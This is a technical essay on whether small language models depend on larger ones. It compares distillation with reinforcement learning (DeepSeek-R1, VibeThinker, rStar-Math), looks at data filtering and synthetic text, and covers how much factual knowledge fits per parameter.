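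Extra parameters therefore help during training, and a model a few times larger than the finished one can provide them. Nobody in these studies pruned a frontier model to phone size, so they don't show whether a much larger parent would help more. Cutting too much at once hurts performance, which suggests that a developer who tried this would have to prune the model through several intermediate sizes.

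## Whether small models can learn to reason without a teacher

A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program marks its answers right or wrong. If small models could match distilled ones this way, a teacher would speed up their training but would not be necessary.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. GRPO, a widely used version, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it scores +3.87 and each wrong one scores −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group and the compute spent on it is wasted. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get at least one right answer in 81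 per cent of groups of 16, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model that solves it one time in 1,000.

Small models usually start with lower success rates, so they run into this difficulty on easier problems than large models do. A teacher avoids it by supplying complete solutions to problems the student would almost never solve.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known comparison of practice and distillation is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

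DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, and rewarded only right answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

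This model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten from R1-Zero's answers.
2. Apply reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
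3. Have the resulting model write many solutions and keep about 600,000 that are correct and readable. Add about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tune V3-Base on the whole set.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek then used the 804,745 examples from the third stage for output distillation. They averaged 5,355 tokens, and nearly half were mathematics problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba and Meta on these examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards, though it expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially.

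| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
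| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest student lost far more on AIME than on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute these students needed by several orders of magnitude if judged by MATH, but only severalfold if judged by GPQA. The choice of starting model matters as well as its size, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on AIME.

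The 32-billion-parameter student came even closer to its actual teacher than the table suggests. The model from the second stage generated most of the reasoning examples, and it appears to be the intermediate version that scored 74.0 on AIME, 1.4 points above the student. The student needs less memory than R1 but similar compute to generate text of the same length, because it uses 32 billion parameters for every token and R1 uses 37 billion.

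### The same base model trained both ways

To test whether the teacher was needed, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone. It trained the model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
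| Output distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

In DeepSeek's tests, reinforcement learning alone brought a 32-billion-parameter model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba, but the model still scored well below its distilled version on AIME and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models relying on this kind of reinforcement learning need enormous compute and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". It added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

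The two training runs used different amounts of compute. The distilled model trained on about 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, which takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6N rule (6 FLOP per parameter per token). In the reinforcement learning run, the model wrote 512 answers per step, about 5.1 million in all. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, writing them and training on them took about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three to four times as much as distillation. Reinforcement learning would have used less compute than distillation only if the average answer had been shorter than about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens.

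Distillation used more compute than reinforcement learning on the small model if the teacher's training is counted. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 600 times the estimate for the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning, though that compute is shared across R1's six students and its other uses. DeepSeek did not test what the small model could have learned from hundreds of times more reinforcement learning, or from better pretraining. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an existing teacher saves compute, but only weak evidence that the student needed one to reach the same scores.

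DeepSeek also had trouble getting reinforcement learning to work on smaller models. Early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models repeated themselves and did not reason more accurately. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and advised other researchers to start with large ones.

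Another experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that size was not the only obstacle. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The mathematical pretraining may have helped the model solve enough problems early on to learn from practice. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from o1's answers.

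Even so, 22.3 per cent is far below the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's 55.5 per cent. The distilled model was built on a newer base model, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Whether practice adds abilities

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If it does only the second, a small model can't use it to get beyond what it learned in pretraining, but a teacher can still help the model solve new problems.

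Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 1 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model solves only the first.

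The real models behaved similarly. In mathematics, programming and image-based problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

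Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, because a model that answers hundreds of times may hit the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where problems are also hard to solve by guessing.

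By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed clearly ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. They conclude that the teacher passed on new ways of reasoning. The Qwen team reported the same contrast for Qwen3, but the difference was only one problem per competition.

This supports Dean's view that small models need large ones, but it places the large model's advantage earlier, in pretraining. R1 was also trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so if such training adds no new abilities, R1's were already present in DeepSeek-V3-Base. The student would then have learned from R1 what a larger base model had learned from text. Yue and colleagues did not test whether a small base model could have learned the same from better text.

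Their measure also counts a model as able to solve a problem if only one of its 256 attempts is right, which is little use to someone who can't tell which one. Raising the success rate from 1 to 60 per cent is a large part of what people mean by learning to solve a problem. Practice could therefore make a small model far more useful even if it only sharpens existing abilities.

Short training is another possible explanation. Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32, which helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. Nvidia researchers argued in "ProRL" (May 2025) that it does. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle,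 the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains in coverage were smaller where the starting model was already strong.

The Nvidia result is good evidence that long training can add abilities, at least on puzzles that were rare in the earlier training text. But Nvidia started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. That model had already learned long reasoning from a teacher, so the experiment does not show what a small model could achieve without one.

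The order of the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. The arithmetic of GRPO gives one reason this could work. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the share of 16-answer groups containing a right answer would rise from 1.6 to 28 per cent, and a problem that had been almost useless for training would provide a regular signal. A teacher's solutions can have the same effect more quickly, so the teacher may be needed mainly to get practice started.

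### Small models that match large ones

VibeThinker-1.5B, the predecessor of VibeThinker-3B, is one of the strongest examples of a small model that reasons well. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the original R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters.

| Competition | Base model | VibeThinker-1.5B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
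| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |

R1's own student of the same size scored 28.9 on AIME 2024. That score therefore reflected how DeepSeek had trained the student, not the limit of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model could achieve.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, saving many versions along the way. For each of four branches of mathematics, they chose the version that solved the most problems when allowed several attempts, and averaged the parameters of the four. They then applied reinforcement learning, giving most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. The design relies on much of what Yue and colleagues found, because fine-tuning supplies a wide range of possible solutions and reinforcement learning makes the correct ones more likely.

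Xu and colleagues put the total training cost at $7,800, which can't include pretraining the base model. They call the fine-tuning stage distillation, so larger models probably wrote the worked solutions, as they did for VibeThinker-3B. Before each stage of reinforcement learning on the 3-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues removed every problem that it always or never solved. The model therefore practised only on problems that its earlier training, including the teachers' solutions, had enabled it to solve some of the time.

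VibeThinker-1.5B shows that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters can do competition mathematics, but it did not learn to do so by practice alone. The model is also specialized. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small models lag considerably behind large ones in general knowledge, and say they released the model as a demonstration, not for practical use.

A Microsoft team came closer to removing the teacher in January 2025 with rStar-Math. A small model solves problems one step at a time and writes Python code for each step, and the system discards steps whose code fails to run. It tries many continuations and scores each step by how often it leads to a right answer. The system then trains the next version of the model on the best solutions and uses the scores to train a second small model to judge steps. After four rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH had risen from 58.8 to 90.0 per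 cent, and the system solved 8 of 15 AIME problems on average.

rStar-Math describes its method as learning without distillation from superior models. That is true of the later rounds, but in the first round DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, with 236 billion parameters, wrote the training solutions, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. The paper reports no run that started without the large model, so it is unclear whether that model was needed even to start the process. The final scores also depend on searching through many solutions to each problem, which takes far more compute than generating a single answer. The method works only where a program can check the result.

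The Tiny Recursive Model is the clearest example of a model trained without a larger one. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published it in October 2025. It has about 7 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as VibeThinker-1.5B, and its training starts from random values, with no pretraining on text. The model keeps a draft answer and working notes, both lists of numbers, and passes them repeatedly through the same two-layer network. Each pass updates the notes and then improves the draft.

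Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the model on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version and 8 per cent in the harder second version, compared with about 16 and 1 per cent for R1.

The Tiny Recursive Model shows that a small network can beat a much larger model on this one kind of puzzle without learning from it. But the comparison with language models is uneven. The tiny model trained on about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped and grids turned, and its training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles. A language model is usually given a puzzle for the first time in its prompt. The tiny model also can't read a question, write a sentence or attempt a new puzzle without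 further training. This result is good evidence that narrow reasoning needs few parameters, but it does not show that a general assistant of a few billion parameters could be trained without a teacher.

### Practice alone below a billion parameters

By 2026, researchers had also made reinforcement learning work on language models much smaller than those that had failed at DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search tool. The training used GRPO, without distillation, on a single machine with four GPUs. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9.2 per cent to between 27.1 and 30.7 per cent on average, depending on the reward, and to 35.2 per cent in the best run. The average covers seven sets of questions, six of which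 the model had not trained on.

Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in each of three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact matches. Rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words worked better. The paper suggests that the difference is related to the spread of rewards within each group of answers, but it does not establish the cause. With partial credit, GRPO can still compare answers when all of them are wrong but some are closer than others, which should help most when a model rarely succeeds.

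This result weakens DeepSeek's advice to use large models for reinforcement learning. The minimum model size seems to depend on the task and on how often the model succeeds at the start, and this model already succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time. But looking up facts is a different skill from solving competition problems, and the experiment covered only one model and one training set.

Qwen3.5-0.8B may also have learned from a teacher before the experiment began, since Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones. If so, the experiment showed that reinforcement learning without a teacher improved a model that had already been distilled.

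## How much small models trained without a teacher still owe to larger ones

A small model can draw on larger ones even if its developer never trained it on a teacher's output. Chatbots may have written some of the web pages in its training text. A larger model may have helped the developer choose which pages to keep, or may have generated part of the text at the developer's request. Developers rarely call this distillation, but it counts in the question of whether large models must come first, and it weakens apparent examples of small models that had no help.

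### Machine-written pages on the web

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have published a great deal of text written by language models. A model trained on that text learns to predict tokens that another model chose, which is accidental output distillation. Some developers also did this deliberately. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* recounts that collections of ChatGPT conversations appeared soon after the release and that developers trained other models on them.

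The amount of machine-written text in a model's training data depends on when its developer collected the pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, using only pages from before 2023 to keep out large amounts of machine-written text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) made the FineWeb collection from the same archive but included pages from 2023 and 2024.

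Even a small share of machine-written text could matter. If language models had written 1 per cent of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, that would be 150 billion, about 35 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into six smaller models. But DeepSeek's examples were solutions it had selected for correctness, and a model probably learns much less per token from a random machine-written web page.

### Filters trained on a large model's ratings

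Most web pages make poor training text, so developers discard the majority of them. FineWeb relies on simple rules, such as dropping pages with many repeated lines. For a smaller collection called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a large model as well:

1. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The team trained a small classifier to predict those scores.
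3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, and the team kept the pages that got 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens.

The team then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 per cent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had already reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, so on that test the filter saved about nine tenths of the training. Penedo and colleagues add that the training text for Llama 3 and Phi-3 went through the same kind of filter. Llama 3 8B, which matched NVIDIA's pruned Minitron 8B without being derived from a larger model, therefore still had help from language models.

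At about 1,000 tokens per page, rating 460,000 pages with a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the compute for training the student. Each rating is a choice among six scores and carries at most 2.6 bits, so all the ratings together contain at most 150 kilobytes of information. Whatever the student learned about science came from the pages, and the ratings affected only which pages it was trained on.

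People could also have rated the pages. At a minute per page, 460,000 pages would take one person about 7,700 hours, or four years of work, far less than the 400,000 years it would take to rewrite a trillion tokens by hand. But human ratings might not work as well, because Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training text.

### Whether a filter needs a large model

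DataComp-LM tested filters more systematically. It trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of words, to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages. It then kept the tenth of the pool that most resembled the good examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of it. Its CORE score is an average over 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

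| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (rules only, no classifier) | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a public set of instructions and answers, most of which came from GPT-4. ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and others answer. Only the filter that used these two sources scored higher on CORE than using no classifier. With better training settings its advantage grew, from 39.7 to 44.1 on CORE and from 25.5 to 38.3 on MMLU.

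GPT-4's text may not be what made the difference, since half of the good examples were human answers from ELI5. The GPT-4 text and the ELI5 posts both consist of questions with clear answers, unlike Wikipedia or books, and that format may have mattered more than who wrote it. The comparison did not include a filter trained on ELI5 alone, or on ELI5 and other human answers, which would separate the two explanations.

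Another of the team's experiments suggests that a filter does not need a larger model. They trained a language model of only 154 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and kept the pages whose words it predicted most confidently. A student nine times as large, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 29.2 on CORE after training on those pages, compared with 27.5 without the filter and 30.2 with the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter. The small model's filter thus gave almost two thirds of the improvement that the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter did. Filtering by asking the much larger Mistral 7B whether each page was suitable gave a score of 28.6. Li and colleagues could not do enough repeat runs to measure the noise, so the order of the filters is uncertain, but Mistral 7B had no visible advantage.

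Later filters have mixed these sources. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took its good examples from five places: pages that a language model had scored above 4 (for English, the Llama 3 ratings behind FineWeb-Edu), OpenHermes and ELI5, real textbooks, educational text that language models wrote, and selected websites. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes the same recipe for a family of small models that run on personal devices. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DataComp-LM classifier with a second classifier trained on synthetic text and a language model's ratings.

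Filters can also increase the share of machine-written pages in training data, because a classifier trained to favour text like GPT-4's answers will probably favour web pages that chatbots wrote. The DataComp-LM pool ends in 2022, so it can contain few such pages, but UltraFineWeb starts from FineWeb, which includes newer ones.

Wang and colleagues supplemented a language model's judgment with a training test to choose their examples. They took a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter model, completed its training with some of the candidate text, and kept the text that improved its scores. Each test takes 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a small model from scratch, and needs no larger model. They also retrained the classifier on labels it had given to more pages. The first round raised the average score from 44.8 to 45.9, but the second lowered it to 45.7, so a filter can't keep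 improving simply by training on its own labels.

### Textbooks to order

In 2023 Microsoft researchers used larger models to write training text as well as select it. For phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, they selected 6 billion tokens of existing code and web text. GPT-4 rated a small sample, and a classifier extended the ratings to the rest. GPT-3.5 wrote another billion tokens in the style of textbooks. After pretraining on both sets, phi-1 was trained on exercises also written by GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it beat models ten times its size that had trained on a hundred times as much text.

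Phi-1 had no official teacher, but it clearly depended on a larger model, which wrote about a seventh of its pretraining text and all of its exercises. Its test scores are harder to interpret as a measure of general ability. Training on exercises prepares a model well for a test made of exercises, and good scores on such a test may be weak evidence of ability in other programming work.

Model-written text is now also used to train models that are not usually considered students. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that the Qwen team collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text for Qwen2.5-Math and supplemented it with synthetic data. rStar-Math, which tried to teach reasoning without distillation, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its later rounds of training used no larger model, but they still built on a base model trained partly on synthetic mathematics.

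How much the student owes to a larger model depends on how its synthetic training text was produced. When a model summarises or rephrases a page, the facts come from the page, and DatologyAI found that a rewriter no larger than the student can provide about half the benefit. But when GPT-3.5 writes a textbook from a list of topics, the facts come from its parameters, so the student learns some of the larger model's knowledge, as in ordinary output distillation.

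### How much of the progress is in the data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Some researchers object that most of this second category is better data. They point out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023, yet performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training text included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what the tests measure. On this view, training has prepared newer models for one kind of test.

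The argument rests mainly on experience in the field, and comparing two finished models can't prove it. It also covers data from very different sources. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and that text doesn't come from a larger model. Improvement from better data counts as distillation only where a larger model wrote, rewrote or selected the data.

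A 2026 experiment separated the effects of data from those of model design. The researchers chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which holds pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained small models with combinations of recipe and collection and measured them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

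At the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same scores by a factor of 12.0. Switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These savings overlap, since multiplying them would give a factor of 44, but the researchers' combined yearly rate works out to only about 15 over the six years.

The budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is tiny by current standards. A compute-optimal run of that size trains about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version took about 10,000 times as much compute. Results at this scale probably understate the value of better recipes, since many changes to model design help mainly by keeping very large runs stable or making them affordable. They may also overstate the value of clean text, because a small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text. A large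 model can tolerate more of it and may run out of training text if the filter is too strict.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. The ten tests consist of everyday and school questions in English, so they would not measure much of what a model learns from the Pile. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment provides little evidence about textbooks written to order or other fully synthetic text.

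If larger models contributed to the twelvefold gain, they therefore did so mostly through filters, and perhaps also through machine-written web pages. The experiment does not isolate this contribution, but results from Wang and colleagues give an idea of it. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested them on nine question sets very similar to those in the experiment.

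| Training text | How the pages were filtered | Average of nine tests | ARC, harder set | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Rules | 42.3 | 25.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 ratings | 44.6 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| UltraFineWeb | Mixed human and model-written examples | 45.9 | 35.7 | 42.8 |

Two thirds of UltraFineWeb's gain over FineWeb comes from the two ARC tests, and there is no gain on HellaSwag. Penedo and colleagues had told Llama 3 to look for knowledge at primary and middle-school level, and ARC's questions come from science exams for those ages. The filter helped most where its instructions matched the test. So part of what looks like a large model's contribution is a human decision about what to look for, which the model applied to 460,000 pages.

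Filters of this kind could explain much of the twelvefold gain on school science but little of it elsewhere. A firmer estimate would require knowing how much compute plain FineWeb saves over OpenWebText, since only the rest of the gain could have come from the newer filters.

### A tenfold gain without distillation

Steven Byrnes gives distillation much of the credit for cheaper models. Critics of that position cite scores on the HellaSwag benchmark as a counterexample, comparing DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. None of the three model families used a teacher or synthetic training text, and the critics say Gopher reached the same scores as the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute.

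The published figures allow only a partial check. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a score of 79.2 per cent for the largest Gopher model, which has 280 billion parameters. But that model took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 25 times as much as the largest Cerebras-GPT, so the claim has to rest on smaller Gopher models. If every Gopher model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a tenfold saving would mean that a Gopher model with about 1.1 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT.

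The scoring method also matters, because comparing one family's length-adjusted scores with another's raw scores could show a saving where none exists. For *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Cerebras Systems used the Eleuther evaluation harness, a public testing program that can score HellaSwag with or without an adjustment for answer length. The eight tests in the five-shot results of *Pythia* (2023) don't include HellaSwag, so the critics' figures for that family may come from a separate evaluation. The factor of ten is plausible but unconfirmed.

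HellaSwag is an imperfect measure, because larger models score higher partly by recognising which endings sound natural. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) tested Gopher models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters and found that larger ones scored better even when they saw only the possible endings and not the situation to be completed.

Even if the gain is real, it isn't clearly algorithmic. Gopher is the oldest of the three models, and nobody has identified a training method that would explain its lead. Its training text is an obvious possible explanation. It included a lot of news and about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, the dataset used to train the other two. DeepMind collected Gopher's web pages in November 2020 and filtered them with rules about length and repetition. A tenfold gain from such text would show that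 better data can greatly reduce the compute needed, with almost no help from language models. That would support the shortcut view, whatever share of later progress came from distillation.

### A comparison that would isolate the debt

Gopher, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on text from before ChatGPT, almost none of which was machine-written. But their developers used older recipes and training runs that were short by current standards, so these models are not a fair test of what a small model could learn without help. Comparing them with a 2026 model would mean crediting larger models with every improvement since then.

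Training a model only on books and newspapers from before computers would rule out machine-written text completely. But the model would also miss modern science, programming and most of the web's questions and answers, so a bad score could be due to those gaps as easily as to the lack of a teacher.

A better test would keep the web pages, model design and compute the same and change only the help from language models. One student would train on pre-2023 pages chosen by rules, and another on pages chosen by a classifier trained only on human-written examples, including many questions and answers. A third would train on pages chosen using a large model's ratings, and a fourth would add text that a large model had rewritten. Training each student for several lengths of time would show whether the first two catch up with more compute or level off at a lower score. A test of reasoning would also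 have to exclude machine-written solutions from post-training.

Li and colleagues came closest to this. They fixed the pool, the model and the compute, and compared filters based on rules, on human-written examples, and on a set of examples partly written by GPT-4. But they compared the sets of examples at only one level of compute, and their human examples were mostly encyclopedia articles, books and web pages. Their run with the most compute trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, using only the filter that had learned partly from GPT-4's text. That model scored 64 per cent on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66, but they didn't train an equivalent model using a filter that had learned only from human-written text.

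## What a distilled model keeps and what it loses

Even with help from a large model in training, a small model has fewer parameters in which to store what it learns. It can store a method for solving equations once and reuse it on many problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact, such as the date a bridge opened, separately. Shrinking a model should therefore hurt its recall of facts more than its reasoning, and the measurements mostly support this.

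### How many facts a parameter can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models store by training them from scratch on short biographies of invented people, worded in many ways. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so that no model could guess them. From each model's accuracy they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored. Storing a birth city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and storing all the details about one person takes roughly 47.

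Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across many sizes and designs, while those trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, enough for the details of some 340 million invented people (not counting their names). Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

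Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in describing the strings, and added strings until the total stopped rising. Their figure is probably higher partly because their models only had to predict the exact strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's had to extract facts from varied sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

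| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 gigabyte |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes |

The last column assumes that the ratios hold at 8 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation for the ratio from Morris and colleagues, who measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters. The ratio clearly depends on the task and the training, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

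A real 8-billion-parameter model will store far fewer useful facts than these figures allow, because web text contains a lot of junk and rarely repeats an obscure fact hundreds of times. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, the model's capacity for useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of every useful passage, much like the web address of a reliable site, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Small models on phones and laptops often use about 4 bits per parameter.

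These limits apply to any model of a given size, with or without a teacher. A teacher can help the student use its capacity well by supplying cleaner text and repeating important facts more often, but it does not increase that capacity.

### Recall still depends on size

Tests on real models show the same dependence on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions ranging from easy to very obscure. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On the fitted line, a model with 8 billion parameters answers about 39 per cent correctly and one with a trillion about 72 per cent. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each token. A mixture of experts can therefore store many facts and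 still take little compute to run, if the computer has enough memory to hold it.

Li also estimated how much open models of the same size have improved over time on this test and on four others.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (questions across many subjects) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (an easier version) | 30 | 0.58 points |
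| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on the two tests of pure recall. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2026 recalls about as many obscure facts as one from 2023, and scores about 15 points lower than a 70-billion-parameter model from either year.

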